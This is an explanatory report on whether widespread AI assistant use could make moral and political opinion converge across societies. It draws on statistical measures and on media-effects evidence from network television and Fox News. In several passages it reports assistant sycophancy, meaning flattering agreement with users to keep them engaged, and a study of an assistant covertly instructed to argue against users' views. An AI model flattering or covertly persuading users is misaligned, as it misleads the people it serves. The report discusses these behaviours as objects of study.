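# Can widespread use of AI assistants make moral and political opinion more alike across societies?

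## What it means for opinion to converge, and how media effects are measured

Convergence of opinion, which some researchers call homogenization, means that people's views on moral and political questions become more alike. Social scientists have long asked whether mass media cause it, since one newspaper or television network can carry the same content to millions of people. The question has come up again with AI assistants, general-purpose conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer questions, give advice and help with writing. More than a billion people have adopted the language models behind them, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), and a handful of firms build the ones that most people use. People in Nigeria and France may now ask the same system whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative. The journalist Matthews points out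 in *Pro-social media* that such systems "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user supplies some context.

Nobody has yet followed users of AI assistants long enough to see whether their opinions converge. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that they will, and list the lack of long-run studies among the open problems. For now, the evidence has to come from older media and short experiments on assistants, and interpreting either requires a few definitions.

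### Three meanings of "more alike"

People who say that opinion is converging may mean any of three changes. A society's average opinion may have shifted. Its members may differ less from each other than before, which is a fall in within-society spread. Or the averages of two societies may be closer together than before, which is a fall in between-society distance.

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance of individual answers from their mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation (SD). Variance has the convenient property that it splits exactly into two parts. For the people of several societies taken together:

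total variance = average variance within the societies + variance of the societies' averages

Suppose two societies of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 40 in one and 60 in the other, and the standard deviation in each is 20. The variance within societies is 20² = 400. The overall average is 50, and each society's average is 10 points from it, so the variance between societies is 10² = 100. Four-fifths of the total variance of 500 is therefore within the societies, even though a 20-point gap between two countries would look large on a chart. If the societies differed in size, the larger one would count for more in both variances.

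| | Averages | SD in each society | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 and 60 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Everyone moves up 10 points | 50 and 70 | 20 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| The averages meet | 50 and 50 | 20 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Each society narrows | 40 and 60 | 15 | 225 | 100 | 325 |
| Each society narrows and the averages part | 30 and 70 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 500 |

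In the second row, both averages have moved a long way, but people's opinions are no closer together. Researchers who find that a new medium raised support for a policy by 10 points have therefore found influence, but whether they have also found convergence depends on whose opinions changed. In the last row, total variance is unchanged, although each society has become much more uniform and the two have moved apart.

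For opinions to converge, people have to move by different amounts. Consider two equal-sized societies whose average opinions are 20 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 20. If everyone moves a tenth of the way toward one common point, the gap between the averages falls to 18, each standard deviation falls to 18, and total variance falls from 500 to 405. The location of the common point doesn't affect these results, so a pull toward 10 narrows opinion as much as a pull toward 50. Uneven uptake can make opinion more varied. If a random half of one society adopts an assistant and shifts by 10 points while the other half doesn't move, the variance in that society rises from 400 to 425.

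Yes-or-no questions, including most votes, need separate handling because the average determines the spread. With a share p in favor, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split. A seven-point rise in support therefore makes a society more divided if it starts at 30 percent in favor, but less divided if it starts at 60 percent.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing people who use a medium with people who do not can misstate the medium's effect, because people choose media that match their views. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Political Impact of Media Bias* gives the example of a 2003 survey of 8,634 Americans, in which 33 percent of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, against 22 percent of the whole sample. Taken at face value, the gap implies that Fox News persuaded 14 percent of the viewers who would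 not otherwise have believed this. But people already inclined to believe it had reason to prefer Fox News. The gap remained when researchers controlled for party affiliation, but that control helps only a little, since two people of the same party can still differ in many ways that lead one of them to a particular channel. People who consult an AI assistant about politics may likewise already differ from people who do not.

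Random assignment removes this problem. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe a 2005 experiment in which Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave some residents of a Virginia county free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* and others free subscriptions to the more conservative *Washington Times*, then compared both groups with people who got neither. The *Post* group was more likely to report voting for the Democratic candidate for governor. So was the *Times* group, though that difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers attributed this to the news itself, since Republican scandals filled the papers that fall. A medium's slant therefore does not reliably predict the direction of its effect.

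Experiments of this kind are expensive, and this one covered 1,011 people in one county and relied on what they said about their votes. A more important limit for studying convergence is that researchers who assign a medium to scattered individuals cannot see what happens once a whole community has it and people discuss what they heard. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a university article by Grimmett, Sourati suggests that people who never use an assistant may still feel pressure to think and speak like the many around them who do. If Sourati is right, assistants influence non-users too, so comparing users with non-users will understate the effect.

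### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

Comparing whole places avoids part of the difficulty. New media seldom reach everywhere at once, and sometimes the order of arrival has nothing to do with local opinion. It may depend on hills between a village and a transmitter, or on how many channels the local cable company had room for. Researchers can then compare places that have the medium with places that do not have it yet. Examples of such staggered rollouts in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) include the spread of cable television across Indian villages, the expansion of the Rede Globo network in Brazil, and a new politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced in their high schools in different years.

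The standard calculation, called difference-in-differences, uses four numbers. Suppose 40 percent of people support a reform in towns that are about to receive a channel, and 50 percent support it in towns that will get the channel later. After four years, the figures are 48 and 53 percent. Comparing only the final figures would suggest that the channel lowered support by 5 points, while looking only at the first group would suggest that it raised support by 8. But support also rose by 3 points in the towns still without the channel, so the estimated effect is an increase of 8 − 3 = 5 points.

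This works only if the towns with the channel would also have gained 3 points without it. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It allows the two groups to start from different levels, as they do here, but requires that they would have changed by the same amount without the channel. Researchers can't prove this because they can't observe what would have happened, so they look for indirect support, mainly by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the channel arrived.

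Jun and Lee stress a subtler difficulty, which grows with the distance between the groups: "the same amount" depends on the scale. Suppose support rises from 50 to 60 percent in the places without the medium, and the places with it began at 10 percent. On the scale of percentage points their expected level is 20 percent. If one assumes equal growth in the odds of support, it is about 14 percent, and an observed 17 percent would count as a negative effect on the first reading and a positive one on the second. Towns in the same county rarely start so far apart. Countries often do. (Econometricians have also found that the usual regressions can mislead when the effect differs between early and late adopters.)

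Most applications of the method use an average as the outcome, such as a vote share or a birth rate. Researchers can instead run the same subtraction on the standard deviation of opinion within each town. The result bears directly on the spread of opinion within a society only if they do this.

### Persuasion rates, intention-to-treat effects and SD units

An effect of 5 points may be large or small, depending on how many people received the message and how many already agreed with it. The persuasion rate adjusts for both. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already on its side, whom it brings over. DellaVigna and Kaplan compute it as

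f = (T − C) / [E × (1 − C)]

where T is the share holding the target view (or voting the target way) in the group with access to the medium, C is the share in the group without access, and E is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who actually received the message. The survey by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, helped to make the rate a common yardstick for very different media.

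In the Virginia experiment, the Democratic share was 29.1 percent in the control group and 36.3 percent in the group given free *Post* subscriptions, and exposure differed by 94 percentage points. Dividing the 7.2-point difference by 0.94 and by 0.709, the control group's non-Democratic share, gives a persuasion rate of about 11 percent.

The 7.2-point figure is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered something, whether or not people use it. Delivery accounts for little of the gap between this figure and the persuasion rate here, because almost everyone assigned a paper received it. When few households watch a channel, the two measures can differ widely, and a tiny shift in a town's vote can accompany a high persuasion rate among the few who tuned in. The intention-to-treat effect is usually the relevant measure of what a medium does to a society, since it includes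 everybody who ignored the medium.

The denominator also calls for some caution, because the same shift in opinion can produce very different persuasion rates. A shift of 5 points means that the message won over 10 percent of the rest of the audience if half already agreed, but half of the rest if nine-tenths did. The formula also assumes that the message pushes nobody the other way. Jun and Lee show that when it does push some people away, the formula gives only a lower bound on the true rate. And a persuasion rate can't show whether opinion converged unless one knows where opinion stood beforehand. If a medium wins over a tenth of the opponents of a view with 30 percent support, support rises to 37 percent and the society is more evenly split than before.

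Attitude scales differ from study to study, so researchers often report effects as fractions of an SD. In the society with an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points on the 100-point scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD, or 0.7 points on the same scale, for an assistant covertly instructed to argue against its users' views on one economic policy. This average includes the 40 percent of participants with whom the assistant never raised the policy. If it had no effect on them, the effect on the others was about 0.06 SD. Measuring effects in SDs can mislead in any study of convergence, because if a medium makes a society's opinions more uniform, the SD shrinks and the same shift in points looks larger. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed SD from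 before the medium arrived.

### What the main views predict

Sourati and colleagues give the fullest statement of the convergence view. They argue that a language model learns the statistical regularities of its training text, so its output favors common patterns over rare ones, and that later training on human ratings narrows the output further. Hundreds of millions of people then take wording, framing and reasoning from the same few models, and what they write enters public discussion and the training data of the next models. Schools and books also spread uniform ideas, but readers had to work through those ideas themselves, whereas an assistant can supply a finished argument. On this account, opinion converges on the outlook of educated, affluent, English-speaking Westerners. Both parts of the variance should then fall, and the societies furthest from that outlook should move most. Much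 of the evidence they collect concerns writing style and creative tasks, so applying it to moral and political opinion is partly an extrapolation. They also grant that some standardization helps people coordinate.

Others expect little effect because, although assistants can persuade, most people seldom have persuasive conversations with them. Velez and colleagues found that a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covertly persuasive ones, and they argue that openly persuasive conversations rarely happen unless a researcher arranges them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also distinguishes the ability to persuade from influence in the world. If this view is right, other forces would still largely determine how much opinion varies within societies and how far it differs between them.

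A third group fears that assistants will divide opinion, either through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user, or through national assistants. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, argue that advertising will strengthen sycophancy, because companies that sell attention profit from whatever keeps users talking, and flattery does. Users would hold their existing opinions more firmly, and the spread of opinion within each society would stay the same or grow. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites reports that governments deliberately build ideological slants into models. If each country's citizens used their own government's model, opinion could become more uniform within societies and further apart between them, as in the last row of the table.

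The remaining view is that assistants draw people toward the political center or toward expert opinion. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) approvingly quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force" and contrasts them with social media, which shifted influence from experts to the public. Matthews expects language models to bring people's pictures of reality closer together, much as three similar networks once did in American television news, and names sycophancy as the main reason for doubt. Drawing people toward the center of their own society's opinion narrows the spread of views and may leave the average unchanged, while drawing them toward expert opinion can move the average far from what most people think. Expert opinion is also clearer on the safety of a vaccine than on the morality of assisted dying, where specialists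 disagree.

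## Network radio and television in the United States, 1920s to 1950s

The American networks are the broadcast case closest to what Sourati and colleagues expect of AI assistants, because a few similar channels displaced many varied local sources. Radio was a local business in the 1920s, and Chicago stations often catered to particular ethnic groups. By the late 1940s almost every station belonged to one of four national networks, which sent much the same programs across the country. Television offered little choice from the start. The average market had only three stations as late as 1965, and ABC, CBS and NBC showed very similar programs. Radio took only about 15 years to reach roughly 80 percent of households, and television only about ten. Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, used this history to test whether narrower media reduce polarization, the distance between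 politicians' positions.

### How fewer viewpoints could narrow opinion

Their model describes a medium by its barriers to access and its variety. Barriers to access are whatever keeps people from using the medium, such as its price or, for newspapers, the need to read well. Variety is the range of political positions the medium offers, in entertainment as well as in news. It depends little on the number of outlets, since twenty stations with the same outlook offer less variety than two newspapers with opposing ones. By this definition, several competing assistants that gave similar answers would also be a low-variety medium.

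Each citizen starts with a position on a left-right scale, and what the person watches pulls on it. In the simplest version,

new view = (1 − a) × old view + a × average position of what the person watches

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the medium's influence. People choose what to watch so as to disturb their existing views as little as possible. Those whose position lies inside the available range can mix outlets until the pulls cancel, and they end up where they began. People outside the range can't do this. Their best choice is the nearest outlet, which is more moderate than they are and draws them inward.

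Suppose the median citizen is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the parameter a is 0.2. If the local press covers positions from 10 to 90, a person at 70 stays at 70, and a person at 95 reads the paper at 90 and moves to 94. If networks covering only 40 to 60 replace that press, the first person moves to 68 and the second to 88. Someone at 55 doesn't move in either case. Opinion narrows because the people furthest out move most. This is the variety effect, the prediction that fewer distinct viewpoints in the media bring the audience's views closer together. The model also predicts that a channel that widens the range, as Fox News did on American cable, should let views spread out.

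The result depends on people being able to switch outlets easily. Campante and Hojman consider a case with two outlets, one on each side of the center, where each person sticks to one. Centrists then move toward the outlet they picked, so low variety can split opinion instead of narrowing it. The model also assumes that people always move toward what they watch, though Campante and Hojman concede that some may move away from it.

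Their composition effect can occur without anyone changing their opinion. They divide citizens into those who always vote and those who vote only if enough is at stake for them. For the second group, the stakes grow with the distance between the two candidates and with the citizen's distance from the candidates' midpoint. If the candidates stand at 40 and 60, a citizen at 50 likes them equally and has no reason to vote. Most people who stay home are therefore moderates. Some of them learn enough about politics from an easy-to-use medium to become regular voters, and candidates move toward the center to win them over.

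Both effects bring candidates closer together, but they move turnout in opposite directions. Under the composition effect, politics grows more moderate because more people vote. Under the variety effect, the public's views narrow and candidates follow, so the choice between them matters less and some people stop voting. Researchers who see polarization fall can therefore look at turnout to judge whether citizens' views changed. In the model, the composition effect brings candidates together in winner-take-all districts like those of the United States, but under proportional representation the same new voters would leave the parties further apart. Television could therefore have different effects on parliaments even if it had the same effect on citizens everywhere.

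### Television and the positions of members of Congress

*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) describes how television reached American counties at different times, partly for reasons unrelated to politics. The government licensed commercial television in July 1941, then banned new station construction less than a year later to save materials for the war. It issued more than 100 licenses between 1946 and 1948. Regulators then found they had placed stations too close together on the spectrum and froze new licenses from September 1948 until April 1952. Large, rich cities still tended to get television first, but station signals carried roughly 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, with 27 people per square mile and no town that counted as urban, got television when Chicago did. Researchers can compare it with similar rural counties that happened to lie far from an early station.

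Campante and Hojman applied the same design, a form of difference-in-differences, to the House of Representatives from 1940 to 1967. They gave each county its representative's score on DW-Nominate, a left-right scale that the political scientists Poole and Rosenthal compute from votes in Congress. Their main outcome, relative polarization, is the distance between a county's score and the average for all counties that year.

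Each additional year of television reduced this distance by 0.0056 (standard error 0.0018), and controls for population, urbanization, race and education barely changed the estimate. Over two decades, the reduction adds up to about 0.11, or roughly one standard deviation of the outcome. Distance from the fixed zero point of the scale also fell, by 0.0031 a year. Campante and Hojman also divided the counties into thirds separately by population, density, urbanization, income and schooling, and ran the comparison within each third. All 15 estimates were negative, and 12 were statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

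An effect of one standard deviation is very large for a media study and calls for caution, partly because the estimate assumes that television's influence kept accumulating at a constant rate for 20 years. Gentzkow ran nearly the same regressions on turnout, and his estimates of how much television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 1970 ranged from 4.1 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on whether he let the effect fade over time and differ between counties. Television also arrived too late to explain most of the mid-century fall in polarization, because the gap between the parties in the House narrowed much more in the two decades before the 1940s than in the two decades after. Campante and Hojman suggest that the media amplified changes that began elsewhere in society.

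A bigger limitation for the question of convergence is that Campante and Hojman measured politicians' positions, not citizens' opinions. A county's score comes from one person, who answers to party leaders and donors as well as to voters. The score also compares the county with the country as a whole, so it is more like a measure of distance between societies than of spread within one. Campante and Hojman argue that distance and spread should move together if national programs pull everyone toward the same point. That is an assumption of their model, and they have no data on how much the residents of any county disagreed with each other.

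### What turnout reveals about the cause

Campante and Hojman conclude that television affected polarization mainly through the variety effect, partly because polarization fell least in poor and less educated counties, where an easy medium should have brought in the most new voters. In the third of counties with the lowest family incomes, the yearly effect was −0.0021 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.0118 in the richest third. Another possible explanation is that people in richer and more educated counties watched more television in the early years, since Gentzkow expected it to spread fastest there.

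The turnout results are harder to explain by dose, because the effect changed direction between counties. Television raised turnout in the fifth of counties where the fewest homes had a radio in 1940 and lowered it in the fifth where the most did. This fits the model, since television gave people without a radio much easier access to politics, while for radio owners the main change was a narrower range of content. Across all counties, the estimated effect was negative but close to zero once Campante and Hojman added their controls.

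Gentzkow found a clearer decline in turnout in the average county. He estimated that television reduced midterm turnout by about 2 percentage points per decade, and he attributes half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s to it. In presidential years the estimated effect was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

He attributes the fall in turnout to a loss of political information, not to moderate candidates. Television offered hours of entertainment and little political coverage, and it drew people away from newspapers and radio, which covered politics more. In a national survey taken around the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and about 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. They were also 25 points less likely to be able to name a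 candidate for the House before the vote. Turnout fell more where a television market covered many congressional districts and stations could give little time to each race. A lack of information would produce this pattern, but voters seeing less difference between the candidates would not obviously do so.

A fall in turnout is therefore weaker evidence for the variety effect than the model implies, but the effect may still be real. In the model, candidates move apart when moderates stop voting. If television kept moderates from voting by leaving them uninformed, something else must have brought representatives closer together, and a narrowing of citizens' views could have done so.

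News became more uniform from place to place. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) uses the contents of 102 local newspapers from 1946 to 1955 to compare towns that got television just before the licensing freeze with towns that had to wait. After television arrived, papers lost readers and advertising income and printed 10.1 percent fewer local stories, while their national wire coverage hardly changed. Residents of different towns thus got a larger share of their news from the same national sources. They also became less likely to vote for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. Local contests had begun to follow national lines, which is a kind of convergence between places, though supporters of the two parties could still disagree sharply.

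### The weaker evidence from radio

Campante and Hojman had no licensing freeze to use for radio. They counted the stations in each county from 1932 to 1941, gave more weight to powerful transmitters, and separated network affiliates from independents. Counties with more radio had less polarized representatives, and the association came almost entirely from network stations, with a coefficient of −0.00019 for network exposure and −0.00001 for independent stations. This difference is expected from the variety effect, because both kinds of station were equally easy to listen to but only the networks narrowed the range of content.

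Campante and Hojman make no causal claim here. Networks chose where to affiliate, and much of the variation comes from large cities, which were changing in many other ways during the 1930s. The contrast between network and independent stations is also less certain than it looks, because independent stations had much weaker transmitters on average and the estimate for them is imprecise, with a margin of error that easily includes the network figure. Turnout doesn't fit the variety effect either, since it was higher where there was more radio, by about the same amount for both kinds of station.

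In the journal version, *Media and Polarization*, Campante and Hojman (2013) replaced the variety effect with an "ideology effect", which covers any change in citizens' views. They replaced the composition effect with a "motivation effect", which changes who votes but not what the public thinks. They still attribute television's influence mainly to the ideology effect, because polarization and turnout both fell. For radio, they now take the rise in turnout as a sign that the motivation effect played a part. This weakens the radio case as evidence of convergence, because the motivation effect can make politicians more moderate without reducing disagreement among citizens.

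### Prior's account of limited choice

The political scientist Markus Prior had already attributed the moderate politics of the network era to who voted, in *Post-Broadcast Democracy*. In his account, the average American household in 1970 received about half a dozen channels, viewers had to cross the room to change them, and three-quarters of early-evening viewers were watching a network newscast. Many of them had little interest in politics but picked up some information because nothing better was on. A few newscasts a week gave some of them enough reason to vote, and because they had weak ties to either party, their votes made elections less partisan. Cable later gave them something else to watch. By 2005 the average viewer could choose among about 100 channels, and fewer than a fifth of households saw a network newscast on a typical weeknight.

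On this account, network television moderated elections without making people's opinions more alike. Gentzkow's finding is hard to reconcile with this account, because if newscasts drew uninterested people to the polls, turnout should have risen when television arrived. Turnout rose in the counties with few radios, where many people may have had no easy source of political news before, but not in most of the country.

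Evidence from after the networks lost their dominance gives Prior more support. If the networks' lack of variety had made opinions more alike, opinions should have spread out as cable grew. Prior's (2013) review, *Media and Political Polarization*, found that elections had become more partisan as media choice grew, partly because less partisan people stopped voting. But most Americans' views on the issues had stayed moderate, and on many questions opinions had become less spread out. Only the most politically engaged had moved apart.

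This counts against a strong effect of media variety across the whole population, but less decisively than it first appears. National trends also reflect everything else that changed in those decades, and there is no comparison group to separate out those influences. In Campante and Hojman's model, a wider range of media affects only people whose views lay outside the old range. If most of those people were politically engaged, the model would predict roughly this pattern of a growing divide among the engaged and little change among everyone else.

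### Heavy viewers and "mainstreaming"

The idea behind the variety effect is older than these tests. Campante and Hojman connect it to the communication researcher George Gerbner, who with three colleagues proposed in 1980 that television has a "mainstreaming" effect. Under this hypothesis, people from groups that otherwise see the world differently come to share an outlook if they watch a lot of television. The amount of viewing therefore matters as well as the variety, and liberals and conservatives who watch for many hours a day should be closer in outlook than those who watch little.

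A single survey can show whether heavy viewers hold more similar opinions than light viewers, but not whether television is the reason, because the two groups may already differ in other ways. People who are retired, out of work or short of money may watch more because they have time and few alternatives, and their similar daily lives could give them similar opinions whatever their politics. Gentzkow warns that comparisons based on hours of viewing suffer from "potentially severe bias" for this reason, so he used the rollout of television instead.

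No study described here has combined the two approaches by comparing how much citizens' opinions varied in places with and without television. The 1952 election survey that Gentzkow used would allow a rough comparison. It recorded the political attitudes of 1,899 people and the county each lived in, at a time when the licensing freeze had left many counties without a station.

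## Fox News on American cable, from 1996

If the variety effect is real, a channel outside the networks' narrow range should have let American opinion become more varied again. Rupert Murdoch launched such a channel, Fox News, in October 1996. It broadcast 24-hour news and commentary, and its coverage was well to the right of ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. Some towns got it years before their neighbors, and economists used this staggered rollout to estimate its effect on elections. Most of their findings concern the average vote, and only a few concern how much Americans disagree with each other.

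### Why some towns got Fox News first

Cable companies in the 1990s were mostly local monopolies with room for a limited number of channels, so a company that added Fox News often had to drop something else. Whether a town had the channel depended partly on which company served it and when that company reached a deal with Fox. TCI was one of the first to sign, and by November 2000 its new owner, AT&T Broadband, offered Fox News in 32.5 percent of the towns its affiliates served. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 percent.

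DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), matched cable listings to election results for 9,256 towns in 28 states. A fifth of the towns had Fox News by the 2000 election. These towns were larger and more urban than the rest, and their cable systems carried an average of about 45 channels, compared with 25 elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore compared towns within the same congressional district or county and adjusted for demographics and cable system size. After that, neither a town's demographics nor its 1996 vote helped predict whether it had Fox News.

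### The effect on votes

Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in other towns in the same district. The difference was 0.7 points between towns in the same county. Both differences are small next to the 3.5-point rise across the whole sample, but if the effect in Florida was midway between them, Fox News moved about 10,800 votes in a state that George W. Bush won by 537.

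The result depends heavily on which controls are included. In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, towns with Fox News moved slightly less toward the Republicans than towns without it. The estimate became positive when DellaVigna and Kaplan controlled for demographics, and statistically significant only when they also controlled for the size of the cable system. An earlier draft found no effect, but it gave a village the same weight as a city, covered only 24 states and included several hundred towns with unreliable data. These are good reasons to prefer the later version, but the change shows how easily a study could miss an effect of this size.

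DellaVigna and Kaplan also ran placebo tests on elections held before the channel could have had any effect. The estimates were close to zero, 0.26 points for 1988 to 1992 and −0.24 points for 1992 to 1996. But their standard errors were about 0.3 points, so the tests can't rule out an earlier trend as large as the effect itself. A more precise test used towns that got Fox News between 2000 and 2003. If the channel had been expanding into places that were already moving right, these towns should have shifted toward the Republicans before it arrived. The estimated shift was −0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.12.

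Ten years later, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used better data on cable lineups and found that nearly 40 percent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News did have it. With the corrected data, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random errors of this kind normally make an effect look smaller, so correcting them should have raised the estimate. It fell instead, which suggests that the errors were not random. The best estimate for the 2000 election is probably about a third of a point.

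Three further results help to explain what Fox News changed:

- **Senate races.** The Republican share of the Senate vote rose by 0.7 points, although Fox News hardly covered most of these contests. The exception was Hillary Clinton's race in New York. In the two months before the election, two of the channel's main shows mentioned Clinton and her opponent 99 times, and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. The effect in New York was no larger than elsewhere, so DellaVigna and Kaplan infer a general shift toward the Republicans and not a response to coverage of particular candidates.
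- **Turnout.** Within counties, Fox News raised the number of votes cast by 1.8 percent. Within districts, the estimate was only 0.5 percent and could have been due to chance. The increase came mainly in Democratic districts, where the channel seems to have brought conservatives to the polls. In their later chapter, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that such mobilization, rather than changed minds, accounts for anything from a sixth of the effect to all of it.
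- **Other channels.** Ten additional cable channels reduced the effect by between 0.13 and 0.19 points. This may mean that competing coverage offset the channel's slant. But every town in the sample already had CNN, so it may only mean that people with more to choose from watched less Fox News.

The effect had not faded by 2004. Towns that had Fox News in 2000 moved another 0.2 points toward the Republicans over the next four years, though this change was not statistically significant. The gap should have closed if viewers had been misled only until they recognized the channel's slant, and also because many of the comparison towns got Fox News in the meantime. DellaVigna and Kaplan think viewers may never fully discount the slant, but they acknowledge that a growing audience could also have sustained the effect.

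### From votes to persuasion rates

The gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points is an intention-to-treat effect. To turn it into a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan needed to know how many more people watched Fox News because their local cable company carried it.

Scarborough, a market research firm, asked people which channels they had watched in the past seven days. It also had people keep a diary of their viewing for a week, and DellaVigna and Kaplan counted diary keepers as viewers only if they had watched for at least one full half-hour block. In the towns they could match to cable data, 16.6 percent of respondents recalled watching Fox News, but only 3.5 percent met the diary threshold.

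The persuasion rate is then

f = (gain in vote share / increase in audience) × t² / d

where t is turnout and d is the share of all adults who voted Democratic. The last term is there because winning over a Democrat changes the vote share by more than winning over a nonvoter. Turnout was 56 percent and d was 30.6 percent, so the term equals 0.56² / 0.306, or about 1.02, and makes almost no difference.

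| Who counts as the audience | Towns compared within | Gain in vote share (points) | Increase in audience (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled watching in the past week | Districts | 0.42 | 12.7 | 3.4% |
| Recalled watching in the past week | Counties | 0.69 | 8.6 | 8.3% |
| Watched for a half-hour, by diary | Districts | 0.42 | 3.7 | 11.6% |
| Watched for a half-hour, by diary | Counties | 0.69 | 2.5 | 28.3% |

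The top and bottom halves of the table describe the same votes. Fox News persuaded either a small share of a large audience or a large share of a small one. The diary measure leaves out people who watched for ten minutes at a time, as many news viewers do. If Fox News influenced them too, the 28 percent rate is too high. The recall measure can overstate the audience, because some people say they watched when they didn't. The audience figures are also rough. They come from 568 towns around five large cities, and DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the recall figure by scaling up the diary figure by the ratio between the two measures for CNN. A persuasion rate for AI assistants would depend just as much on whether the audience includes everyone who has ever asked a political question or only those who ask one every week.

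### Channel numbers and a few extra minutes

Within a few years almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places that had it with places that didn't. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used differences in its channel number. People flipping through channels tend to start among the low numbers, where the popular networks are, and often stop before they get far, so Fox News attracts more viewing on channel 25 than on channel 65. Its number depended largely on when the local cable system upgraded its equipment and the order in which the system signed up new channels. Cable companies rarely changed the numbers afterward, to avoid confusing customers.

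Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, households watched about 2.5 minutes more of the channel a week, and the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The channel number was unrelated to how places had voted in 1996 or to how much satellite subscribers in the same zip codes watched Fox News. Satellite companies used one lineup for the whole country, so the second result suggests that cable channel numbers did not depend on local taste. The estimated effect on votes is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points, and when Martin and Yurukoglu compared places within the same county, the interval included zero.

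The estimated effect for MSNBC was close to zero, but this is weak evidence that liberal slant fails to persuade. MSNBC had a much smaller audience than Fox News and no clear slant until around 2006. Even in 2008, the language in its transcripts was not far to the left of CNN's.

The Fox News estimate of 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes a week can't be scaled up to longer viewing. If it could, an hour a week would make a person about 7 points more likely to vote Republican, and 14 hours would add 100 points, which is impossible for anyone who already had some chance of voting Republican. The estimate describes only people whose viewing depends on the channel's number, and Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that these people have weaker political attachments than most and are easier to persuade. The 2.5 minutes are also an average over all households. Most probably watched no more than before, while a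 few watched much more, so nobody knows what 2.5 extra minutes do to one person. Finally, because channel numbers rarely changed, a difference of 2.5 minutes a week in 2008 may reflect years of additional viewing.

Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model of how people choose channels and how their views then change. They estimated that if Fox News had never been on cable, the Republican share would have been 0.5 points lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The 2000 figure is fairly close to the estimates based on the rollout. The later figures depend on assumptions about heavy viewers and about how influence builds up over the years, neither of which can be tested with the channel numbers. The model also puts the persuasion rate among Democratic viewers in 2000 at 58 percent, twice the highest rate in the table above, which is another reason to treat its larger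 estimates with caution.

### Later elections and local newspapers

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) also used channel numbers in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, estimating the effect separately for each election from 2000 to 2020. They found little effect in 2000 and 2004. By 2012, lowering the channel number by one standard deviation raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 0.5 points, and in 2016 and 2020 by about 0.6. The effects on recent Senate and governor elections were similar, and those on House elections were somewhat larger. They conclude that Fox News has helped make state elections follow national party lines, because it covers national politics.

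The study also used survey answers from about 661,000 Americans, which measure opinion more directly than votes do. A lower channel number increased the share of people who called themselves Republicans by about 0.75 points and moved policy views to the right by about 0.01 SD. Both estimates are noisy, and in most periods the shift in policy views was not statistically significant. That shift is about the same size as the effect on votes. In an evenly split electorate, the standard deviation of a single vote is 50 points, so a 0.6-point change in vote share is also about 0.01 SD.

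Small shifts in opinion can still change what governments do. Ash and Galletta (2023), in *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government*, found that exposure to Fox News led local governments to collect less in taxes and other revenue and to spend less. This happened partly because local Republicans won more elections and partly because voters' own views on taxes and spending changed.

Fox News also affected people who never watched it, because its slant spread to local newspapers. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of local newspaper articles with speeches by Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Where people watched more Fox News because of its channel number, local papers' wording became more like that of Republicans. The change appeared only several years after the channel arrived, and the researchers attribute it mainly to a shift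 in local political preferences, which the papers seem to have followed.

### How the average can move while people grow further apart

Whether these shifts made opinion more or less varied depends on who watched. Suppose opinion in a society averages 50 on a scale from 0 (furthest left) to 100 (furthest right), with a variance of 400, and a fifth of its members watch a channel that moves each of them 10 points to the right. The average rises to 52 whoever watches, but the variance can rise or fall.

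| Viewers' average beforehand | Nonviewers' average | Variance beforehand | Variance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (left of the rest) | 53.75 | 400 | 356 |
| 50 (same as the rest) | 50 | 400 | 416 |
| 65 (right of the rest) | 46.25 | 400 | 476 |

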